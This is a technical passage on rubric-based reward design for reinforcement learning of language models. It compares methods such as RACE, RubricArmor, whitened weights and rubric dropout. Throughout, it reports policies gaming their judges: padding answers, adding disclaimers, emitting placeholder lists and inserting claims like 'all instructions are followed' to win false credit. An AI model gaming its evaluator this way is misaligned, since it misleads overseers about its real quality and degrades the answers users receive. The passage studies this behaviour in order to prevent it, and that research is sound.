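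Taking the minimum helps only if the three scores don't share the same errors. If each score had an independent 20% chance of being wrongly high, all three would be wrongly high only 0.8% of the time. But the same judge gives all three scores in one call, and a judge that has inferred a missing statement may also report that the statement is there. Taking the minimum also produces more false noes. If each score had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly low, a response that meets the item would lose credit about 14% of the time. The results of Egashira and colleagues suggest that the extra false noes are usually worth accepting, because they mostly slow training.

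The full MetaRubric method also lowers the whole reward if the response makes unsupported claims, rewrites unclear items during training and adjusts their weights. It gives a bonus when a small model can answer factual questions using only the response. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy items when trained with MetaRubric, compared with 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. When Fan and Yoon removed the coverage and support checks, along with the penalty for unsupported claims, the score fell by 1.22 points, and the score on questions about dental X-rays fell by 2.59.

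These differences are small and come from single runs, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. The same policy scored 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard when trained without any of MetaRubric's changes but with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On that test, changing the training algorithm helped at least as much as changing how the judge gives credit.

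## How training exploits what the checklist leaves out

Training can make a model's answers worse even if the judge never makes a mistake. The reward counts only the items on the checklist, so a fault that no item covers doesn't lower a response's reward. If responses with that fault also tend to meet more of the items, training makes the fault more common.

In the running example, the four responses earn 7, 8, 6 and 5 points. Suppose Responses 1 and 2 are longer than the others and each contains an unsupported claim that no item covers. Their advantages are 0.45 and 1.34, an average of 0.89, while the two responses without such a claim average −0.89. Training therefore favors unsupported claims even though every verdict is correct. More generally, let *f* be 1 for responses with some feature and 0 for the rest. Then, over the group,

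average of (advantage × f) = covariance of f with the reward / standard deviation of the reward

Training leaves an unlisted fault alone, on average, only if the fault is unrelated to the rest of the reward.

Adding a checklist item against unsupported claims helps only if the item has enough weight. The two responses with an unsupported claim average 7.5 points and the two without one average 5.5, so an item worth 1 point still leaves the responses with claims with a positive average advantage. An item worth 2 points makes the averages equal, so training discourages the claims only if the item is worth more than 2 points.

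*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how faults missing from the checklist affect the reward by editing an untrained model's answers to clinical cases. Adding a recommendation for a needless high-risk test raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase made. In another test, adding correct material that no item asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. An accurate judge should have given no credit for such material, so part of this increase may come from lenient verdicts.

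### Judging with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training judges. The three models on their reference panel compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the checklist and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

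The judges without the checklist saw each pair in both orders. They rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
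| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts. The same judges made both comparisons, so differences in their ability can't explain why the results conflict.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons judged without a checklist.

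The size of the gap depends partly on the instructions for judging without a checklist. They included conciseness as one of the five qualities and told the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to one that lists many items and gets several wrong. Instructions that stressed thoroughness might have produced a smaller gap. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors. An answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3, so a longer answer with the same share of false claims gets a lower rating.

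*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in four fields, with other policies and two other judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to one trained on the weighted sum when judging without a checklist. It excludes ties and inconsistent answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
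| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training and the writing better. Their results for science were nearly opposite, so a single judge's preference without a checklist is weak evidence there.

One medical prompt in the paper was "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum answered with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for it. One item required that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text. This run had a length penalty, but it started at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters, so the answer didn't trigger it.

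### Presence and absence items

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance between two kinds of checklist item. A *presence item* rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting. An *absence item* rewards it for avoiding an error or fault. A language model sorted the 12,956 items in 500 of their medical checklists. Presence items had 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows the points-weighted share of items that the original and trained models met.

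| Type of item | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence items** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
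| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence items** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The policy's score rose 14.9 points on presence items and fell 2.0 points on absence items. The largest gain was on items about safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The researchers argue that checklists become unbalanced because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

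A checklist item that broadly rules out errors covers many faults at once, but a yes-or-no verdict penalizes only the first. For example, once a response fails the item "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions," further errors don't lower its score on that item. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If 5% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, a response with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and a response with 50 claims has an 8% chance. When every response in a group fails the item, it doesn't help distinguish between them.

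During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared different checkpoints' answers to the same prompt. Answers that met more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The number of presence items met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect, which suggests that errors rose mainly because the answers made more claims. The number of absence items met had almost no correlation with length.

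These correlations can't establish the cause, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. The direct test would be to train one policy on the existing checklists and another on checklists with more weight on absence items. Mahmoud and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence items have 22.5% of the weight, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But the policy had trained on the original checklists in both cases, so HealthBench's better balance can't have changed what it learned. The smaller decline may come from the prompts, since answers to the HealthBench prompts grew by two-thirds, while answers to the other prompts almost tripled in length.

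### The combining rule as another cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation, because changing only the combining rule recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss on the physicians' consensus items. The researchers also tested whether length was to blame by halving the maximum response length. Answers became 42% shorter, but the consensus score rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

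Another of their experiments used no reinforcement learning. They trained the model to imitate the response that scored highest on the checklist in each set of six samples. The trained model scored 66.3 on the consensus items, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. So using a checklist to choose among existing responses needn't cause harm, although the result also depends on how good the sampled responses were.

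The two explanations partly overlap. A judge that reads the whole checklist and gives one score can take off points for a fault that isn't on the list, so part of the gain from implicit aggregation may come from the judge making up for omissions. ProRubric, which groups items into blocks, also adds faults to the checklist through its failure clauses. With these clauses, recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. Removing most of the clauses lowered the trained policy's consensus score from 36.8 to 34.5. Even ProRubric left the policy far below the untrained model, so changing how the items are combined fixes only part of the problem.

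### A run that produced shorter answers

Checklist training doesn't always make answers longer. In the small run by Rao and Callison-Burch, the average answer to the validation prompts had fallen from 1,097 to 733 tokens by the checkpoint with the best checklist score. But response length had no clear trend over all 50 training steps.

Several differences from the medical runs could explain this. The prompts came from AdvancedIF, and each contained at least six instructions about things like tone, format, length and what to avoid. Extra text can break such instructions, while in the medical runs it mostly gave the model another chance to meet an item. The checklists were also shorter, with about 7 items instead of about 26. The original answers were roughly twice as long as in the medical runs, which left more to cut, and training lasted about a tenth as many steps.

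The judge probably did little to discourage long answers. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, the same judge model identified 70% of the answers labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too long. A checklist item asking for a concise answer would have little effect if the judge rarely detected failures.

### Items against gaming

The simplest remedy is to add the fault to the checklist. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues noticed the policy adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into answering yes. They added two questions to every checklist, one on whether the response is free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and one on whether it is complete, without the last sentence cut off.

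They say that the two items fully addressed the problem. When they removed the items, the policy again produced artifacts or overlong responses that misled the judge. They give examples but don't report how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also trained their judge on human verdicts, which made it harder to mislead.

The all-or-nothing reward probably made the two items more effective, because failing either one removed the entire reward. In an equally weighted sum of these two items and ten others, a response that failed one of the two would lose only a twelfth of the reward, and a self-evaluation that earned two false yeses would more than make up for the loss. Such items work only against faults that the developer has already seen.

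### Revising items during training

Whoever writes a checklist before training can't anticipate faults that appear only after the policy has changed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) therefore revises checklist items during training by comparing pairs of responses. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to do research and write reports, also changes its checklists during training.

Revising a checklist on a fixed schedule doesn't guarantee that it will keep giving different responses different scores. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer prompts and to write checklists, alternating between the two. On 100 fixed prompts, every response in a group got the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800, and in 44% by step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from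 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

Their method, RACE, updates checklists when the rewards stop separating responses. If a group's rewards are nearly equal, RACE first checks whether the responses themselves are nearly identical. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ, it blames the checklist and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Once high, nearly equal rewards persist across many groups, RACE stops training the policy and trains the checklist writer on the saved pairs. The reward for a new checklist is

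(new score of the saved higher response − new score of the saved lower response) / old difference

The method treats an old difference below 0.05 as 0.05 and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the old checklist gave two responses 0.91 and 0.90, a new checklist that gives them 0.90 and 0.80 earns the maximum reward, because 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 is above the limit.

Chen and colleagues report that RACE did better than the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight of their test tasks. But RACE restores a training signal without checking that the signal agrees with quality. It selects pairs of responses that the old checklist scored almost equally, and those scores still determine which response should score higher. If the response with the slightly higher score has a fault that the old checklist doesn't cover, the new checklist is rewarded for favoring that response more strongly.

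### Items that separate good answers from excellent ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best responses. Their theoretical analysis traces over-optimization to rewards that can't reliably tell excellent responses from merely great ones.

A standard result about reinforcement learning shows why the top matters so much. If training penalizes the policy for drifting from the original model, with strength β, the ideal end point is

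new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 10% of the original model's responses are excellent, 10% are complete but contain an error the checklist doesn't cover, and 80% are ordinary. The checklist gives the first two kinds a score of 0.9 and ordinary responses 0.5, and β is 0.1. After ideal training, 47% of responses are excellent, 47% contain the error and 7% are ordinary. Adding an item that lowers the flawed responses' score to 0.8 cuts their share to 24% and raises the share of excellent ones to 66%. Ranking the ordinary responses better would have little effect, since few of them remain. Real training stops short of this end point but moves in the same direction.

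The original model rarely produces excellent responses, so a developer may need examples from stronger models or rewritten answers. A reward model trained on those examples can learn to recognize the stronger model's style. A checklist can instead describe what makes an answer better in terms that apply to any model's response. Zhang and colleagues compare great and varied responses to find checklist items that distinguish them, and report that the resulting rewards substantially reduced over-optimization.

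### Repairing checklists before training

A developer can also search for omissions before training exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a response that meets every checklist item but is still bad. For a question about the capital of France, such a response might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A judge confirms that the response earns full reward, and another model confirms that the fault seriously lowers its quality. A repair step then rewrites the checklist, and the method accepts the change only if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new items. The process repeats until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change, up to a maximum of seven rounds.

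The researchers first tested the checklists on pairs of responses where the better one was known. RubricArmor's checklists picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults without writing a response. The average checklist grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items on one set of tests, so the gain didn't come from longer lists.

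They then trained three policies with GRPO on checklists for 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, first as measured and then adjusted for response length.

| Checklist used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.5 / 15.6 | 27.7 / 28.9 | 48.8 / 40.0 |
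| Written directly | 19.8 / 18.2 | 32.9 / 30.2 | 51.9 / 41.7 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 23.6 / 22.8 | 40.0 / 31.9 | 52.8 / 41.9 |
| RubricArmor | 25.1 / 24.3 | 39.6 / 33.6 | 53.9 / 42.4 |

For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the length adjustment cuts RubricArmor's gain over the original model from 11.9 points to 4.7. It also removes most of *Chasing the Tail*'s lead over directly written checklists. Better checklists helped, but longer answers still seem to account for much of the improvement. Yang and colleagues describe the adjusted results as indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. They didn't report false credit or compare the training reward with an independent score as training went on.

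Repair can also mean leaving an item out. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author, gives the example of a checklist with one item for the correct capital of Australia and two for style. A stylish wrong answer then beats a plain "Canberra". The paper's method tests each proposed item twice. It first writes a strong answer that fails the item, edits the answer to meet it, and asks a judge which version is better. It then starts with an answer that meets the item and edits it to fail. The method keeps the item only if the judge prefers the version that meets it both times. This should remove items that reward padding, because adding unnecessary material doesn't improve a good answer.

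Reading a checklist is a poor way to find harmful items that look plausible. When researchers added one such item to HealthBench checklists, a model that compared the text of the original and altered versions identified the better checklist 40% of the time. When the model compared responses written to meet each version, it was right 91% of the time. Comparing responses also gave the best training result on 13 of 15 combinations. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, its length-adjusted win rate was 38.5, compared with 35.7 for *Chasing the Tail*.

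The score of 35.7 calls for caution, because *Chasing the Tail* scored only 31.9 in the RubricArmor experiments with the same policy and test. The two papers used different models to write the checklists, and the 3.8-point difference between their results is larger than either new method's lead over *Chasing the Tail* for this policy. The choice of model that writes the checklist may therefore matter as much as the method for improving it.

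## Overlapping items and dropping items at random

A checklist can include the same requirement more than once. *Rubric Dropout* prints a 16-item checklist for a question about the age at which children most often get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the joint. One item requires the response to say that the injury becomes much less common after age 5. Another requires the same point with a reason, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that states it. A response can satisfy all three by making the point once, with a reason, under that heading.

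In the running example, items A, B, C and D have weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and D requires clear headings. If the checklist had two more items that stated D's requirement in different words, each worth 1 point, the available points would rise from 10 to 12.

| Response | Reward, one headings item | Advantage | Reward, three headings items | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
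| 2 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −1.34 | 0.42 | −1.67 |

Response 1 overtakes Response 2, although Response 2 is still the only one that meets B. Training also starts to reinforce Response 3, which it discouraged before. The three items about headings act like one item of weight 3, but a developer reading the list sees only items of weight 1.

Items can also repeat across prompts, because many checklists in a dataset include generic items such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can then earn those points whatever the rest of the answer contains.

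### Why verdicts on different items agree

Repeated requirements are one reason verdicts on two items are correlated. Another is that good qualities go together. For example, a response that gets a dose right is more likely to explain the risks correctly, because both depend on understanding the case. The judge can also make the same mistake on several items, such as answering yes to all of them when the response has a confident tone.

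When items repeat each other, or the judge makes the same mistake on several items, a single shortcut can be rewarded more than once. A trick that gets a false yes on one headings item will probably get one on each copy. If a confident tone misleads the judge generally, it gains points on unrelated items. This doesn't happen when items are correlated only because good answers tend to satisfy both. An answer that shows an understanding of the case tends to do well on both the dose and risks items, but a trick for the dose item doesn't require that understanding, so it gains nothing on the risks item. A high correlation is therefore not a problem in itself, and you can't tell its cause from the number alone.

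Correlation also changes how much a set of items influences training. The variance of the points in a group is

variance = sum over items of w²p(1 − p) + 2 × sum over pairs of items of w × w′ × covariance

where *p* is an item's pass rate and *w* and *w′* are the weights of the two items in a pair. Each of the three headings items contributes 0.25 to the first sum, or 0.75 together. The three pairs add another 1.5, which brings the total to 2.25. That is nine times the contribution of one headings item, and three times what three unrelated items with the same pass rate would contribute.

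Shared mistakes also weaken an argument for scoring items separately, which is that random errors average out. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* derives the variance for *m* items whose errors are equally variable and have the same correlation ρ with one another. With equal weights, averaging removes as much noise as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items would. For five items with a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. The variance of the error falls to 68% of its original value, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. Adding more items hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, however long the checklist is.

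### Measured correlations

Correlations of this size occur even between criteria that experts designed to be distinct. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, by Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), former management consultants scored 210 responses from three AI research agents on data accuracy, analysis, relevance, execution and format, each on a scale from 0 to 3. A senior expert had reviewed these five criteria to remove overlap, but their correlations still ranged from 0.45 (data accuracy and format) to 0.74 (data accuracy and execution), with a mean of about 0.60. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the criteria probably measure two or three underlying factors.

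These grades came from humans rather than a training judge, and part of the correlation comes from responses that failed completely. All seven responses from OpenAI's o3-deep-research that scored zero on any criterion scored zero on all five. The figures also pool different prompts and agents, while GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt from one policy. One consultant graded all five criteria for a given response, so a general impression could have influenced every score. The correlation of 0.6 therefore can't be read as the correlation between a judge's errors, which the formula for averaging requires.

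Yazdani and colleagues study a setting closer to training. Their Rubric Response Theory, a statistical model, assumes that verdicts on different items are independent once a response's quality is known. To test this, they fitted the model to 48 responses per prompt. For each pair of items, they counted how often responses met both, one or neither, and compared these counts with the model's predictions.

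The fitted quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between items, measured by *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other. The remaining dependence was concentrated in items with similar text. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share showing leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than the model would produce by chance. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of that level.

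Repeated items would produce this leftover pattern, so repetition is measurable, but it seems to account for less than half of the dependence. The rest isn't necessarily real quality, because "quality" in this model is whatever raises all the verdicts together. A judge that is lenient toward long or confident responses would have the same effect, and the test can't distinguish that leniency from a response being better in every respect.

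### Whitened weights

The simplest remedy is to delete duplicates. *Recursive Rubric Decomposition* (RRD), the method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, splits broad items into narrower ones and prompts a model to reject each new item if the list already covers at least 70% of its meaning.

The final checklist can still contain repetition. For a prompt requesting the shortest possible sales email about website-speed services, RRD expanded its checklist from 7 items to 30. Two of the 30 check whether the email says that a faster site ranks higher in search results. Most of the others also reward adding something, even though the user wanted a short email.

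For the correlation that remains, RRD uses *whitened* weights:

weights ∝ Σ^(−1/2) × 1

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances and covariances of the items' scores, and 1 is a list of ones. The formula turns the correlated scores into uncorrelated combinations and gives those combinations equal weight. It doesn't require labels showing which response is better, but it doesn't account for how important each item is.

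Whitening corrects only part of the double counting. Take *r* identical items that are unrelated to the rest of the checklist, with every score standardized to a variance of 1. (The formula breaks down for exact copies, so this is the limit as their correlation approaches 1.) Each copy gets a weight of 1/√r, compared with 1 for a unique item, and together the copies count for

r × 1/√r = √r

Three items about headings therefore have 1.73 times the influence of one, down from 3 times with equal weights. Using Σ^(−1) instead of Σ^(−1/2) would give each copy a weight of 1/r and bring their total influence to 1. That would be the best choice if all items were equally informative. RRD's rule comes from a worst-case argument for cases where nobody knows how informative each item is.

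The researchers first tested the weights by using checklists to pick the better of two responses. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with two judge models.

| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
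| Equal | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Assigned by a model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Whitened | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

With GPT-4o, whitened weights get about three more JudgeBench pairs right than model-assigned weights. But the order is the same in all four columns, and PPE is large enough that the difference there is unlikely to be chance. A further test suggests that whitened weights do better partly because they account for overlap. When RRD searched longer for new items, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights.

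Whitened weights also gave the best overall results in training. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 82.8 with whitened weights, 81.3 with equal weights and 80.6 with model-assigned weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 71.1, 68.6 and 68.0, in the same order. On HealthBench-Hard, whitened weights led by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The researchers didn't measure false credit, so these results don't show whether whitening makes a reward harder to exploit.

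Estimating the covariances is also difficult. Each prompt has its own items, so the estimates have to come from responses to that prompt. RRD samples eight responses and ends up with about 20 items on average. Eight responses can vary in at most seven independent directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them alone could not be inverted without an adjustment.

### MatrixReward's correlation discount

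*MatrixReward* keeps the assigned weights and mixes them with weights calculated from the current group. Its judge compares every pair of responses on every item, and a response's score on an item is the share of comparisons it wins. The calculated weight of an item is

weight ∝ spread × sum over the other items of (1 − correlation)

The spread is the standard deviation of the item's scores after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. An unrelated item adds 1 to the sum and an identical copy adds 0, so repeated items get smaller weights.

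The size of this discount depends on the checklist's length. If *r* of *K* items are identical and the rest are unrelated, the copies together have r(K − r) / (K − 1) times the influence of a unique item with the same spread. For three copies, that is 1.5 in a five-item checklist and 2.8 in a 30-item checklist, where the discount has almost disappeared. *MatrixReward* used checklists of three to five items, a range in which the discount works reasonably well.

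An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method averaged 63.02 on four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with 60.24 when only the assigned weights were used. Another rule, which used the distribution of scores on each item but not the correlations between items, averaged 61.46. That rule also measured spread differently, so the full method's 1.6-point lead over it can't be credited to the correlation discount. The same model was the judge in training and on the benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of any gain would remain with a different judge.

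The method's final reward depends on how close a response's weighted scores are to the best in the group on each item, and how far they are from the worst. In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers whitened these distances, and the average fell to 61.05. Their explanation is that whitening gives less weight to quality that many items share and more to the peculiarities of single items. Any correction based only on correlations runs this risk, because it discounts qualities that occur together as well as requirements that repeat. Here the weights already included a correlation discount, so the whitened version may also have corrected twice for the same correlations.

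### Dropping items at random

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, changes which items count but not their weights. The idea comes from *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a neural network's units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

Without dropout, the paper's 8-billion-parameter policy, trained on medical checklists of about 30 items, learned to exploit its judge. The reference judge's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. In a similar run on science questions, every late response reached the length limit.

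With dropout, each training step removes a share *f* of the checklist items at random, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. A new random set is removed each time the prompt comes up. All 16 responses in a group lose the same items, because otherwise a response could rank first just because the items it failed were missing. The judge still grades the full checklist in a single call, so dropout neither adds nor saves compute.

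With only four items, as in the running example, dropout can remove one at a time. These are the advantages in each case:

| Item dropped | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or A | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| B | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| C | −0.23 | 1.61 | −0.23 | −1.15 |
| D (headings) | 0.00 | 1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

Responses 3 and 4 differ only in their headings, so they get the same advantage when D is dropped. When B is dropped, training discourages Response 2, the best of the four. Averaged over the four possible choices of item to drop, the advantages are 0.43, 0.92, −0.30 and −1.05, so the responses rank in the same order as without dropout.

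This points to something surprising about the method. On average, dropout does not make a shortcut less profitable compared with everything else. *Rubric Dropout* shows that if each item has probability *f* of being dropped, every response's expected lead over the group mean, in points, shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f. A factor that all responses share makes no difference once GRPO standardizes the rewards. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

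f(1 − f) × sum over items of w²(v − p)²

where *v* is the response's verdict on an item. (This describes the lead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also changes with the items dropped.) The noise is largest for a response whose lead depends on one heavy item, and smaller for one that leads by the same amount on many light items. The paper suggests that this slows the learning of single-item shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but presents the argument as intuition and not as an established mechanism.

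The formula doesn't distinguish shortcuts from real achievements. Response 2 scores highest because it meets B, so its advantage is among the noisiest, even though B may be the most valuable thing for the policy to learn.

### Results of random dropping

The experiments covered three policy sizes and two fields, medicine and science. The table shows the average score the reference judge gave between steps 400 and 600, on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for science.

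| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropping items are 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. For the largest policy, dropping half the items also reduced false credit from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. At step 600 in science, the training judge accepted nearly the same share of items without dropout (89.5%) as with it (88.3%), while the reference judge accepted 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it.

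In science, the improvement was greatest on items that need substantial content. The reference judge's acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on items asking for a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on items asking for an example.

The largest medical gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy with half the items dropped scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The two runs had the same settings but differed by 3.1 points, more than any of the medical gains. The science result for the largest policy is more convincing, because both dropout rates raised the score by more than 6 points. The researchers ran nearly every other setting only once.

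Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the items dropped. By step 600, it had lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have given a much better policy than the dropout run produced late in training. Dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training. Extending the runs to two full passes through the data didn't close the gap between them.

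Dropping items at random seems to do more than delay the decline. The researchers compared runs at equal levels of false credit, because the added noise might only slow learning, making a dropout run decline in the same way but later. At 40% false credit in medicine, the reference score was 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with half the items dropped. At 35% in science, the scores were 50.8% and 52.5%. However, each comparison again uses only one run per method.

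The best dropout rate is uncertain. In medicine, the largest policy scored 28.7 with 20% of the items dropped, 28.5 with 40% and 27.7 with 60%, which was below its score without dropout. The noise formula can't explain why 60% did worse than 40%, since f(1 − f) is 0.24 for both. The researchers think dropping 60% leaves too few items to cover everything that matters. In this study, concentrating weight on the items that currently separate responses, as POW3R does, also gave a lower score than ordinary training.

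Yazdani and colleagues found that judging only a random half of the items lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points, which seems to conflict with the gains above. But they used a much stronger training judge and selected the best checkpoint from early in training, so there was probably less exploitation for random dropping to prevent. Its main effect would then have been to discard useful information.

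### Dropping similar items together

Random dropping works poorly on repeated items, because a requirement still affects the reward if any copy of it remains. If dropout removes each item independently with probability *f*, it removes all *r* copies of a requirement with probability f^r. With three copies and a rate of one half, that is 12.5%. The probability can be even lower if the number of dropped items is fixed. In the six-item version of the running example, dropping exactly three items removes all three headings items in only 1 of 20 steps on average. *Block dropout* treats the copies as one unit and removes them together about half the time.

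Dropping items in blocks also increases the noise on repeated items. When the three headings items are dropped separately, they contribute three times as much noise as one item would. When they are kept or dropped together, they contribute nine times as much, the same as a single item of weight 3. So if noise limits shortcuts, splitting a requirement into copies protects the shortcut, and grouping the copies removes that protection.

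To build the blocks, the researchers converted each item's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then linked items whose similarity was at least 0.62 out of a maximum of 1. They split any group that grew too large. The resulting blocks are only approximate. In the nursemaid's elbow checklist, two items that both ask for a peak between ages 2 and 3 ended up in different blocks. In a checklist for a question about dice, one block combined two different requirements, identifying the multiples of 5 and listing the odd numbers.

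Block dropout still did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, with about half the items dropped in each case:

| Policy | Reference score, science | Reference score, medicine | False credit, science | False credit, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | +1.5 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| 4 billion | +1.8 | +2.8 | −2.4 | −1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.2 | +1.9 | −2.7 | −3.4 |

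The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single number. Each method was run twice in medicine, and the 2.8-point gain comes from the later runs, where block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout scored 23.1. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1 to 26.2. Averaged over both runs, the gain from block dropout is about 0.9 points.

The researchers also measured how much of a dropped item's signal remains in the kept items. For each dropped item, they found its highest correlation with any kept item, then averaged these figures. Among items on which the responses differed, this *leakage* fell from 41% with ordinary dropout to 7% with blocks. A large drop was almost guaranteed, because the researchers built these blocks from the verdicts themselves, grouping items whose verdicts had a correlation of at least 0.6. Training used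 text-based blocks instead, so the 7% shows only what ideal blocks could achieve, and it comes from only eight prompts.

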